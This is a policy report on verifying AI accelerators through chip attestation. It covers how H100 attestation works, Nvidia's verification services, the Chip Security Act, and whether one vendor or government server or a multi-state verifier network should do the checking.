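# Who should verify AI chips: a single national or vendor server, or a network run by several states

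## What does a chip attestation prove, and whom must the checker trust?

In attestation, a device sends signed statements about its identity and its firmware or software, and another party checks them. Recent AI accelerators, the processors on which companies train and run large AI models, can do this. Attestation is usually used in cloud computing. A bank that rents a machine, for example, wants to know that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has tampered with the software before it sends any customer data. Governments are interested in attestation for other reasons. The United States limits exports of advanced chips, and Nvidia, the largest supplier, announced on 30 November 2026 that foreign providers of rented AI computing must install its tool for confirming the identity and location of chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*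 (2026). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists security features inside chips among six ways for states to check one another's compliance with future rules on AI.

A chip's statement is useful only once somebody checks it, and the check is of little use a year later without a record. The verifier is the party or server that checks these statements and issues a verdict. In a single backend, one vendor or government runs the only verifier that counts, while in a verifier network several parties, including rivals, each run one. The choice matters most where the parties distrust each other, since a state has little reason to accept a verdict from a server its rival controls. How much a verifier network could change depends on what a check involves and which parts of it require trusting someone.

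### One attestation, step by step

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced an attestation on Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator. Nvidia has published only outlines of the design, so they reconstructed the sequence by intercepting calls inside its driver and its attestation software.

Attestation starts with a permanent key that Nvidia burns into each chip's fuses during manufacture. The key is different for every chip, and only one security processor inside the chip can read it. It is the private half of a pair, which the chip uses to sign. Anyone with the public half can check a signature but cannot produce one. Nvidia issues a certificate for the public half, a signed statement that the key belongs to a genuine Nvidia device. At start-up the chip combines its fused key with measurements of its own firmware to derive a second pair, the attestation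 key, which it uses to sign its reports. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of code or configuration that changes whenever the original changes, so different firmware gives a different attestation key.

The verifier first sends the chip an unpredictable random number, called a nonce, which the chip must include in what it signs. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues explain in *RFC 9334*, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) document that sets out a general architecture for remote attestation, that a matching nonce shows the chip signed after the verifier chose the number. An operator therefore cannot replay an old report from before some tampering. However, the nonce does not show when the chip took the measurements it signed. A chip may have measured its firmware at start-up, weeks earlier. Signed timestamps would be an alternative, but they need a trustworthy clock,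 and many protected environments have none of their own.

The chip's reply, called the evidence, is the set of signed statements it produces for one attestation. On the H100 it holds 64 records, each with the hash of some component, and a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and of the vBIOS, the start-up firmware on the card. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer describes loading a modified Nvidia kernel driver on the host machine and finding that the check still passed. An answer in the thread explains that the chip signs measurements of the vBIOS, the fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but that the attestation does not examine the kernel driver itself. To catch that change, a verifier needs a separate attestation from the machine's main processor.

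A valid signature shows only that the holder of some key signed the evidence. To connect that key with the manufacturer, the verifier follows a chain of certificates, five on the H100, each signed by the one above it. At the top is Nvidia's self-signed root certificate. Its key is the manufacturer root key, from which every chip's certificate derives its authority. The driver gives the verifier three of the five certificates, including the root, but the verifier discards that root and uses its own copy, because a compromised driver could supply a false root to match a false chain. The copy contains nothing secret, so a verifier in any country could hold one.

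Manufacturers also need a way to withdraw a certificate, for instance after a key has leaked. So the verifier checks the certificates in the chain with a revocation service, which reports whether they are still valid. Nvidia runs one, and its *API Documentation* lists three possible answers: good, revoked or unknown. The sample answer, from September 2024, is valid for exactly one day and is signed with a key that Nvidia certified. A verifier that wants answers as fresh as the sample has to query the manufacturer daily, no matter who runs the verifier.

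The verifier then compares the measurements in the evidence with reference values, the list of approved firmware and driver measurements. Nvidia supplies these values as signed files with their own certificate chain. The verifier reads the driver and vBIOS versions from the evidence, fetches the files for those versions, checks their signatures, and compares the measurements. If any measurement doesn't match, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. A match shows that the firmware is on the manufacturer's list, but it can't show whether that firmware has flaws or hidden functions.

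The check then produces a verdict. The current version of NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists about thirty entries for each chip, including whether the nonce matched, the signature was valid, the measurements agreed with the reference values, secure boot was on, and debugging functions were off. Other fields give the status of each certificate chain, the hardware model, and an identifier unique to the chip. Intel's attestation service can handle Nvidia's GPUs together with Intel's own processors. Intel (2026) prints a sample verdict for two chips of Nvidia's later Blackwell generation, with one overall true-or-false result and a long list of details for each device. A certificate that Nvidia has put on hold produces a separate warning, and someone then has to decide how much it matters.

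### The roles, and where trust enters

Birkholz and colleagues designed the RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS) architecture to fit any processor and any protocol. It is an informational document, not a binding standard, and its five main authors include engineers from Intel and Huawei. It describes roles but leaves open which organisation fills them.

The attester is the device that produces evidence. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues a verdict, which the RATS vocabulary calls an attestation result. The relying party is whoever acts on the verdict, such as a licensing office or a treaty body. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to sign evidence securely, for example by issuing a certificate for the chip's key. A reference value provider, also typically the manufacturer, supplies the values that the verifier compares with the evidence.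 One owner writes the rules by which the verifier judges evidence, and another writes the rules by which the relying party judges verdicts. An organisation may hold several roles or share a role with others. For an H100, Nvidia is both endorser and reference value provider, and it is also the verifier if the customer uses its cloud service.

A 2026 draft in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* explains that a separate verifier is useful because evidence can be complicated, and it is unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to appraise it. For example, a licensing office that cannot interpret 64 hashes has to trust a verifier that can.

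In the RATS architecture, this belief is recorded as a stored key. The relying party keeps the public key of the verifier, or of an authority above it, and accepts verdicts that carry a matching signature. The verifier keeps the endorser's key. The licensing office, as relying party, therefore trusts the verifier, which trusts the manufacturer as endorser. A relying party can also require the verifier to attest to its own condition first. This guards against malware on the verifier's server but offers little protection against an owner who writes dishonest rules for it. A verifier can narrow its trust by storing the keys of individual chips instead of the manufacturer's. It must then either confirm those keys with an endorser or examine the devices itself, and Birkholz and colleagues note that using an endorser scales better when there are many devices.

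A checker who trusts the manufacturer's key must also trust the factory. If a chip's key is generated outside the chip, someone must protect the machine that generates it and the path it takes to the chip. Generating the key inside the chip removes this problem, but an attacker who can swap public keys on the production line may still get his own key certified. Birkholz and colleagues state that anyone who compromises the provisioning of keys can forge evidence. No later check would reveal the forgery, because the signatures would be valid.

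### Passport and background check

Messages can travel between these roles in two basic patterns. In the passport pattern, the chip sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a verdict back and presents it to the relying party, much as a traveller shows a passport to a border officer. In the background-check pattern, the chip sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier and receives the verdict, much as an employer contacts an applicant's previous employers.

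The two patterns differ in who sees the evidence. Under the passport pattern, it goes to the verifier and the relying party gets only the conclusion. Under the background check, it passes through the relying party, which can read and keep it unless it is encrypted for the verifier. Birkholz and colleagues treat this as a privacy matter and note, for example, that learning a device has weak firmware helps an attacker choose a target. The stakes would be higher for AI chips, because the evidence and its accompanying certificates identify individual devices. A foreign office that collected them from thousands of accelerators could estimate how many a country reports and how well it maintains them. A government might let that office learn that a chip had passed but refuse to let it collect this information.

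In the passport pattern, a relying party that holds only the verdict cannot repeat the check or pass the evidence to a second verifier. The chip's operator keeps the verdict and chooses when to present it. The process also stops if the verifier is unreachable. In the background-check pattern, the relying party decides where the evidence goes. The same chip can use both patterns for different relying parties. The verifier and the relying party can also be one machine, as when a government checks the chips itself, which puts the evidence, the verdict and the decision in one place.

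### What a verdict leaves out

Nvidia's list of claims has no field for location, user or workload, the facts an export office or treaty body would most want.

A valid report from a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor contains nothing about where the host machine is, as Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) point out in *Proof of Cloud*. An operator can move the work to hardware in an uncontrolled building, and the verifier will receive the same kind of report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes the same gap for Nvidia's GPUs. The gap also weakens the rest of the evidence, because physical possession makes new attacks possible. Rezabek and colleagues cite researchers who extracted attestation keys from Intel processors with equipment that cost under $1,000, and anyone who holds such a key can sign anything with it. Those attacks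 were on main processors, and Gu and colleagues judge that probing inside a GPU package is difficult and likely to destroy the chip. However, Nvidia's security model excludes such attacks, so it gives no assurance against them.

Other parties can supply some of the missing information, but the checker must then trust them too. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, can time a chip's replies to limit how far away the chip can be. Rezabek and colleagues propose another method, in which the cloud company's own signing key ties the machine to its data centre.

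Knowing a chip's location would still not reveal who is using it. TecnoAndroid notes that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. The US Commerce Department has separate rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026.

The GPU's evidence covers only firmware and configuration, not what the chip computes. The main processor's evidence adds some information. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how a remote party can check a signed measurement of the virtual machine's software together with the GPU's report. This identifies the software present at launch but not what it was used for, because a general-purpose training program has the same fingerprint whether it processes weather records or malware. Baker and colleagues list the verification of workload code as an open research problem even where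 the system software is verifiable.

Attestation is least useful for chips that never report. Baker and colleagues distinguish checking declared uses of computing power from searching for undeclared ones, which includes looking for hidden data centres, and on-chip features help mainly with the first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the same difficulty with retrofitting, since somebody has to locate existing chips, through self-reporting, intelligence work and whistleblowers, before anyone can add new mechanisms to them. When Nvidia's monitoring tool was still optional, Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that operators could decline to take part. The November 2026 requirement narrows that gap for the firms it covers, but not for a smuggler who never installs the tool. In the RATS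 architecture, a relying party by default treats a device as non-compliant until it receives a good verdict, so silence can count against a chip, but only if the relying party knows the chip exists.

### Five jobs inside "running the verifier"

Running the verifier involves five tasks, and different parties could do them.

| Job | What its holder does | RATS role | For an H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
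| Vouching for keys | Certifies each chip's key and withdraws certificates | Endorser | Nvidia |
| Setting reference values | Decides which firmware and driver measurements count as approved | Reference value provider | Nvidia |
| Checking | Sends the nonce, examines the evidence, issues the verdict | Verifier | Nvidia's cloud service, or software that the customer runs |
| Storing records | Keeps evidence and verdicts, and controls who can read them | None | Whoever saves the verdict |
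| Acting on the result | Grants or refuses a licence, a key or access | Relying party | The user, who decides whether to put the GPU into service |

Checking the evidence is the easiest job to move away from the manufacturer. Intel's service can either forward GPU evidence to Nvidia or check it with its own verifier, but that verifier still depends on Nvidia for the reference values and the status of certificates. A country that set up its own verifier in the same way would also depend on the manufacturer for both.

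The RATS architecture (Birkholz and colleagues) lists auditing and logging among the properties that a working system often needs, but it gives no one the role of storing the records. This hardly matters to a bank, which needs the verdict only for the length of one connection. Under an export licence or a treaty, a dispute may arise years after the check, when the chip has moved or its firmware has changed and the record is the only evidence left. Whoever controls the record can then delete a chip's history or refuse to produce it. Shared custody means that no party can read, alter, withhold or delete the verification records alone.

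Shared custody concerns how the log is stored, while a quorum is the number of verifiers that must agree before a joint verdict stands. A verifier network can have either without the other. For example, three states might each check every chip and require two matching verdicts, but keep the only complete log on a server that belongs to one of them.

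## Who checks AI chips today?

Nvidia does most of the checking of its own chips. The US government decides who may buy the chips and punishes violations, but it relies largely on export papers, site visits and what companies report. Congress is close to passing a law that would require checks on exported chips and let the Commerce Department choose who carries them out.

### Nvidia's verifier and the services behind it

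A customer who wants to verify a GPU can send the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), a verifier that Nvidia runs in the cloud. NRAS returns its verdict as a signed token in a standard format, which the customer can pass to any relying party that accepts Nvidia's signature. Nvidia offers the service to organisations that do not want to run their own verification equipment, and says it can serve anything from one workstation to data centres with thousands of GPUs.

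Nvidia's NRAS runs inside an attested enclave, a protected area of a processor that can send signed evidence about the software it contains. But a verifier's evidence about its own condition gives little assurance to a customer who distrusts its owner.

NRAS uses Nvidia's revocation service and its Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) Service, which stores the reference values. Nvidia generates these values each time it builds a driver or vBIOS and keeps them in what it calls a "single, authoritative source". They cover the GPU's fixed hardware settings, firmware, state during start-up and operation, the microcode that the driver loads, and a signed block of proprietary data.

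Nvidia's attestation and manifest services have the same privacy notice. Nvidia collects IP addresses and information about the GPU, including the chip's unique identity and certificates. It uses this information to provide the service and for security, debugging and troubleshooting, and deletes it when it is no longer needed. The notice sets no minimum or maximum storage period. Nvidia can therefore learn which chip was being checked and which network address the request came from, but it does not promise to keep the record.

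### Fleet Intelligence, from the server to Nvidia's cloud

NRAS answers requests one at a time. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends such requests regularly and displays the results for all of a customer's GPUs. It is free and has been generally available since May 2026.

The customer installs a software agent on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reads data on power use, temperature, memory errors, and the links between chips, and streams it to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. It cannot change the server's configuration. Customers can check what the agent sends by reading its source code, which Nvidia has published, and by writing sample output to their own disks. The published code does not cover the cloud service that receives the data.

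For attestation, the agent collects evidence from the GPU and sends it over a secure channel to NRAS, which returns a pass or a fail to the Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia runs both services, and the customer sees the result on a dashboard in Nvidia's portal. The checks run daily or on demand.

Customers can download a report on their GPUs that includes the current integrity status. The report would give an export official much less information than a full verdict, which has roughly thirty entries per chip. Nvidia's announcement also does not mention a signature, which the official would need to rule out editing by the customer.

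Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of data-centre chips, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but attests only the last two. The H100, the Hopper chip whose attestation Gu and colleagues traced, can produce evidence. Fleet Intelligence does not use that evidence, so its inventory of Hopper chips relies on what the agent reports from the customer's own server.

Fleet Intelligence cannot attest the A100, H100 and AD102-series GPUs that investigators have found on smuggling routes. The nonprofit C4ADS examined transactions between 2022 and 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of these GPUs moving through regional trade routes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

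Nvidia has explained less about verifying location. In its May announcement, it groups GPUs into "compute zones", sets of servers that a customer has enrolled at the same physical or cloud location, but does not explain how anyone would confirm that location. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, report that Nvidia is developing a method that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The company would then operate both these landmark servers and the verifier. The method will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

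### From an optional tool to a requirement

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. The company says it aims to combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The tool's results are meant for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

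Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. By comparison, the company says its own DGX Cloud service runs on hundreds of thousands. The 100,000 figure shows that the software works at scale, but TecnoAndroid notes that it does not measure how well the software detects diversion.

Nvidia will also continue to visit customers' sites after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It will apply the Commerce Department's new rules on remote access worldwide.

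Press accounts differ on who presents the results to BIS. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) describes a tool that customers use to verify their chips during an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* describes Nvidia verifying the chips. If customers present the results, they control what the auditor sees, as in the passport pattern. If Nvidia sends the results directly, BIS can learn about a failed check without the customer's help.

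According to Infobae, Nvidia also hasn't said when the requirement will start, which chip generations it will cover or what will happen to a provider that refuses. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia hasn't said how audits will check location. Until Nvidia names the generations, it is unclear whether the requirement will cover Hopper chips, which Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest.

A year earlier, in December 2025, Nvidia had introduced the software as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" whose data the customer would manage. It also said that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. According to Infobae, Nvidia confirmed to Reuters at the time that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling.

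By early November 2026, Nvidia had reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian companies that wanted to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, which receive a public endorsement and preferred access to scarce chips. Tom's Hardware, which cites Bloomberg for the condition, notes that participation was otherwise voluntary and that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer who used the software. The 30 November requirement seems to change this for neoclouds, since The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* describes it as a duty to provide additional location information for US government audits.

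Some customers may welcome Fleet Intelligence if it makes an export licence easier to obtain. New Commerce Department rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Nvidia partner that operates in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if promising to use it helped his customers win approval.

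Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, presented the tool to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December as a way to detect and prevent smuggling. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) added that no company can stop smuggling alone and committed Nvidia to sharing information with the US government, the only government he mentioned as a recipient.

The Megaspeed case shows what Nvidia's physical checks involve. Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company under US and Singaporean investigation over suspected chip diversion, and it denies any wrongdoing. Tom's Hardware quotes Huang as saying in the autumn that Nvidia had studied all of the company's deployments and counted every GPU. In his Senate statement, he acknowledged that media reports had raised additional questions about Megaspeed and said Nvidia would continue to investigate. A count shows only where the chips were on the day it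 was done, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, did this one itself.

### The five jobs in December 2026

BIS has different information than Nvidia does. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS learns the quantities and end users of exported chips from licence applications and export filings. These records show past shipments but not what is in a data centre now. BIS requires inventory logs and half-yearly reports only from a class of approved foreign data centres called Data Center Validated End Users. It can also inspect sites and review a company's export documents.

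| Job | Nvidia | Cloud provider or other chip owner | BIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching for keys | Certifies keys and runs the revocation service | No role | No role |
| Setting reference values | Writes, signs and hosts them | No role | No role |
| Checking | Runs NRAS and visits customers' sites | Installs the agent, and can run a verifier that relies on Nvidia's data | Inspects sites and reviews export documents |
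| Storing records | Keeps fleet data and results in its cloud | Can download reports | Keeps licence applications and export filings |
| Acting on the result | Grants or withholds partner status | Decides whether to keep a GPU in service | Grants or refuses licences and imposes penalties |

Nvidia is the only one of the three with a part in all five jobs. BIS has the strongest powers to act on a result, but it depends on others for evidence from the chips. The current arrangement is close to a single backend, although customers can still run their own verifier and nobody has yet made Nvidia's verdict a legal condition of export.

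All of this applies only to Nvidia's products. A system that covered every maker's accelerators would also need certified keys, reference values and a revocation service for each other maker, including AMD and the Chinese manufacturers.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, was introduced on 8 May 2025, and its House counterpart, H.R. 3447, followed a week later. As introduced, the House bill would have directed the Commerce Department to require location verification on chips before export, according to AGORA's summary, *Chip Security Act* (2025). It would also have created a duty to report diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee replaced this text with a substitute on 26 March 2026 and approved it 42 to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

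The substitute allows a wider choice of checks. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), exporters would have to build security mechanisms into the supply chain, potentially including on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers. A legal attestation is a company's signed declaration and involves no evidence from the chip. BIS would write the rules and exporters would carry them out.

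The budget office expects the work to need ten more employees at BIS and to cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Its estimate covers finalising regulations, processing licence applications, identifying unlicensed exporters and reporting to Congress, but not staff to operate a verifier.

Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor, put a detailed version into an amendment that he offered to the annual defence bill in June. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that go to, or move within, a foreign country. The mechanism must allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, such as a country under a US arms embargo. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies.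 The amendment lists four kinds of mechanism:

- Periodic audits or inventories at the approved site. The text does not name the auditor.
- Periodic declarations that all chips are accounted for. A company with headquarters in the United States, its subsidiary, or another entity that the Secretary considers reliable may make them. The US company must also certify that it keeps continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal.
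- Location checks in which a "trusted landmark server" times a chip's replies. The text does not specify who owns the server or who has to trust it.
- Any other method that the Secretary determines can show, with significant confidence, that nobody has diverted the chip.

Nvidia, a contractor, or BIS itself could therefore run the landmarks. A foreign or international body could in principle qualify as a reliable entity for the declarations, but only if the US Secretary of Commerce chose it.

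The amendment is more specific about who would receive the results. The final rule may require companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails, after reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The Secretary may also verify the ownership and location of exported chips and keep a record of each chip's location and current user. Anyone involved in designing, making, selling or distributing the chips could have to provide information for this record. The Secretary would not have to use these powers, so the law would allow a US government register but not require one.

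Huizenga's text does not give foreign governments access to the record. It would require the Commerce Department to explain how its rules apply in countries whose laws require local data storage or protect privacy, and to offer some flexibility there.

The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, a geofence (a function that disables a chip outside a set area), or physical changes to hardware for location checks. Its requirements also do not apply to chips inside the United States, so American data centres would send no equivalent data.

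The amendment defines covered chips by their export-control classification, which includes products from Nvidia, AMD and other makers. The Secretary must assess the competitiveness of foreign chips every year. The Secretary may also waive the requirements on several conditions, one of which is that existing export powers have not dealt with a large enough volume of foreign chips that the rules do not reach.

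The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its requirements new, untested and potentially infeasible. Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, later told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's staff had assured him in technical talks, but never in writing, that the company could comply. Infobae, which reported his account, notes that Nvidia did not confirm it. Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced processor to verify an operating licence before it connects.

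The Chip Security Act could now become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reported that Senate leaders would include the Act in an amendment to their version of the bill. In November, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) confirmed that the Senate version contained the Act and noted that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. The House-passed version contained no comparable chip provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

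Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites unnamed sources who said that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval negotiators needed to put the Act into the final package. The sources described the changes to the bill as minimal. In early December both chambers still had to pass the package, though Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland expects the Act to direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad.

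### BIS, the exporter or an accredited auditor

If the Act passes, the Commerce Department will have to decide who does the checking. Avellar, an independent researcher, and Grunewald, of the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describe ten methods that BIS could put in place within about a year to check where chips are, who has them, or what they are used for. They assign the work to BIS, the exporting company, or an independent auditor whom BIS has accredited.

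BIS has the legal authority and some experience, but it lacks money and up-to-date technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the agency for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would still not fully meet its needs. They rate on-site inspections as highly effective but labour-intensive, so they recommend them mainly for high-risk exports.

Exporters could carry out checks voluntarily or because BIS makes them a condition of export. They know their customers and can review contracts, shipping records and corporate ownership. Under current law, Nvidia and the companies that build servers with its chips are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it intends to divert the goods. BIS treats warning signs in a transaction as a reason to inquire, and exporters may not deliberately avoid learning about them. A manufacturer that runs a verifier may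 see more of these signs, because its own records would show missing chips and failed checks.

Accredited auditors would do some of BIS's work, but BIS has no system for accrediting them yet. They could inspect data centres in person, direct staff through a building by live video, or review an exporter's customer checks.

Any inspector can be deceived. A 2026 US indictment accuses three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Prosecutors allege that the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left the facility. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening by serial number first, then requesting cryptographic attestation from a powered-on chip. A replica without a genuine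 chip would fail this test, but the inspector would need a verifier to check the attestation, which today usually means relying on Nvidia.

Location checks based on timing would divide the work differently. Avellar and Grunewald propose that chip makers such as Nvidia or AMD write the firmware and set up the landmarks, and that BIS periodically ask exporters or users to start a check. The landmarks would also record the results, so the manufacturer would take the measurement and hold the first copy of the result. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million for the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark network.

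Random return requests would check chips without using the manufacturer's servers. BIS or an auditor would pick serial numbers at random, and the owners would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would compare the chips' identifiers with export records, and a late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

The extra work for data centres would be small, since they already replace faulty chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year. The diplomatic posts would have more extra work, because they would need secure storage and staff who could recognise a swapped serial number. BIS would also need a central registry of chips and their owners.

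BIS would keep most of the resulting records, whichever of these operators ran the checks. Inspectors would upload photographs and reports to a BIS database, and exporters would submit their documents to its online platform. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could later help to monitor international agreements on AI. Other states would then need either access to BIS's files or a way to make their own checks.

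## What speaks for a single backend, and what power does it give its operator?

A single backend is easier to set up and run than a network of states, and it keeps sensitive information among fewer people. But everyone else must trust the operator, who could abuse that trust in ways outsiders would struggle to notice.

### The case for one operator

A single operator can write the rules, update the firmware and start checking, while members of a network must first agree on all of this. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites an estimate that timing-based location checks could be ready in as little as six months. A demonstration on H100 chips used Google's cloud servers as landmarks, so an operator might not need to build its own. In AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), James Petrie, a chip-security specialist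 who once worked on firmware at Intel, says the firmware update would take Nvidia little work.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, warns in *The Architecture of AI Leadership* that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. This delay matters less for a firmware update. CSIS also notes that no worldwide set of trusted landmarks exists yet, and that creating one would need a lot of international coordination. Coordination would be harder for a network, whose members would have to agree on every landmark.

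The money saved by using a single backend matters less. Transformer estimates that a landmark costs roughly $25,000 a year and that 100 to 500 are needed. Five states that each ran a full set would together pay between $12.5 million and $62.5 million a year. By comparison, *The Chip Security Act*, by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the Act, cites an estimate that smugglers took chips worth $5 billion to $7 billion into China in 2024.

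With a single operator, it is also clear who must answer for a failure. Congress can summon a US company or agency, but no parliament could summon a whole network of states. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on 3 December 2026, the chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether companies can be trusted with sensitive technology without perpetual oversight and demanded that Nvidia preserve all relevant records (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Responsibility can still be unclear inside one company. Lawmakers said that Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, had described its general counsel, Tim Teter, as responsible for export compliance, while Teter told them he was not in charge of it (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*). Nvidia has since announced a new post of chief compliance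 officer, TechRadar reports.

A single operator can keep a failed check secret, which helps investigators. An operator who learns that a chip has moved may want to see where the next shipment goes before the smugglers find out that the move was detected. In a network, any member that saw the failed check could warn them, and one member might be the government that the smugglers supply.

Customers may also prefer that only one party receive the evidence, because it reveals details of their fleets. A timing check alone reveals less. The Action Fund says it would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles and reveal nothing about the customer's computations.

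A lone operator can declare a failure without anyone else's consent. If a network's rules require several verifiers to agree, a state that benefits from diversion could refuse. However, rivals can influence a government without having a vote. According to The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*, Reuters reported in June 2026 that the United States had held off blacklisting more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, because the Trump administration was trying to avoid more tension with Beijing.

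### A vendor or a government?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that company control protects customers from government surveillance. Companies would receive the location data, with no live feed to agencies, and would notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The Action Fund adds that chip makers already collect more invasive data, such as power consumption, which can reveal when a customer is training a model.

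*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, makes a similar case. Under Dorsey's proposal, companies would choose the method that suits their products and report only potential diversions. The Commerce Department could require further mechanisms if those methods proved insufficient.

This arrangement limits what the government sees, but the company sees everything. Nvidia already requires foreign neoclouds to install Fleet Intelligence, which records power use, and a legal duty to report could take away other customers' choice of whether to install it. The limit on what the government sees depends on the wording of the law. CSIS notes that the 2025 bill let the Secretary of Commerce monitor how customers use chips after export and collect data from exporters. Huizenga's 2026 amendment would let the Secretary keep a record of each chip's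 location and user. Under either text, the government could obtain data from the company without evidence of diversion.

A government operator has no chips to sell, can compel companies to produce documents, and could check AMD's accelerators as well as Nvidia's. Its officials can brief legislators in private about cases that must stay secret. But BIS is short of money, and foreign customers would be sending their data directly to another state. A vendor has the engineers and the tools. Transformer reports that Nvidia sees distrust abroad as a threat to its market share, which gives the company a commercial reason to protect its customers.

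For a customer outside the United States, a server run by Nvidia may differ little from one run by the US government. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026) that Huang told the Senate that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully".

### What an operator could do unnoticed

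Either kind of operator would have the powers below. An outside audit would reveal some abuses but not others.

- The operator could pass a chip that failed, or fail one that passed. An owner whose chip wrongly fails can run Nvidia's checking software and dispute the verdict, but an owner who gains from a false pass has no reason to complain. An audit would reveal both errors if the operator had kept the chip's original evidence, because the auditor could repeat the check. It could not do so from the verdict alone. A chip maker that runs the verifier could also certify a key of its own and sign evidence for a chip that does not exist. Repeating the check would not expose that.

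- It could ignore a chip that stops reporting. Huang told senators that computers often stay in boxes for weeks or months before customers set them up, and CSIS notes that large cloud companies rarely run all their chips at once. Silence therefore often has an innocent explanation. An auditor with an independent list of exported chips could find the missing ones, but it would be harder to prove that the operator had deliberately failed to follow up.

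- It could watch customers' fleets. Jacobs notes that Fleet Intelligence also records how heavily each GPU is in use and how much memory bandwidth it takes up. Customers can inspect the data that leaves their servers. They cannot see what the operator's staff later read or copy, and an audit would reveal this only if the system logged every access and staff could not edit the log.

- It could change the reference values. A manufacturer could add firmware with a hidden function to the approved list, or send a different list to one country. An audit would reveal the change if outsiders had kept dated copies of the lists from several countries. It would not reveal what the firmware does.

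- It could cut off the service. The customers affected would notice immediately, and an audit would help mainly to distinguish a deliberate cut-off from a fault. Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, according to Jacobs, so the harm would depend on whether a licence or a customer required a recent verdict.

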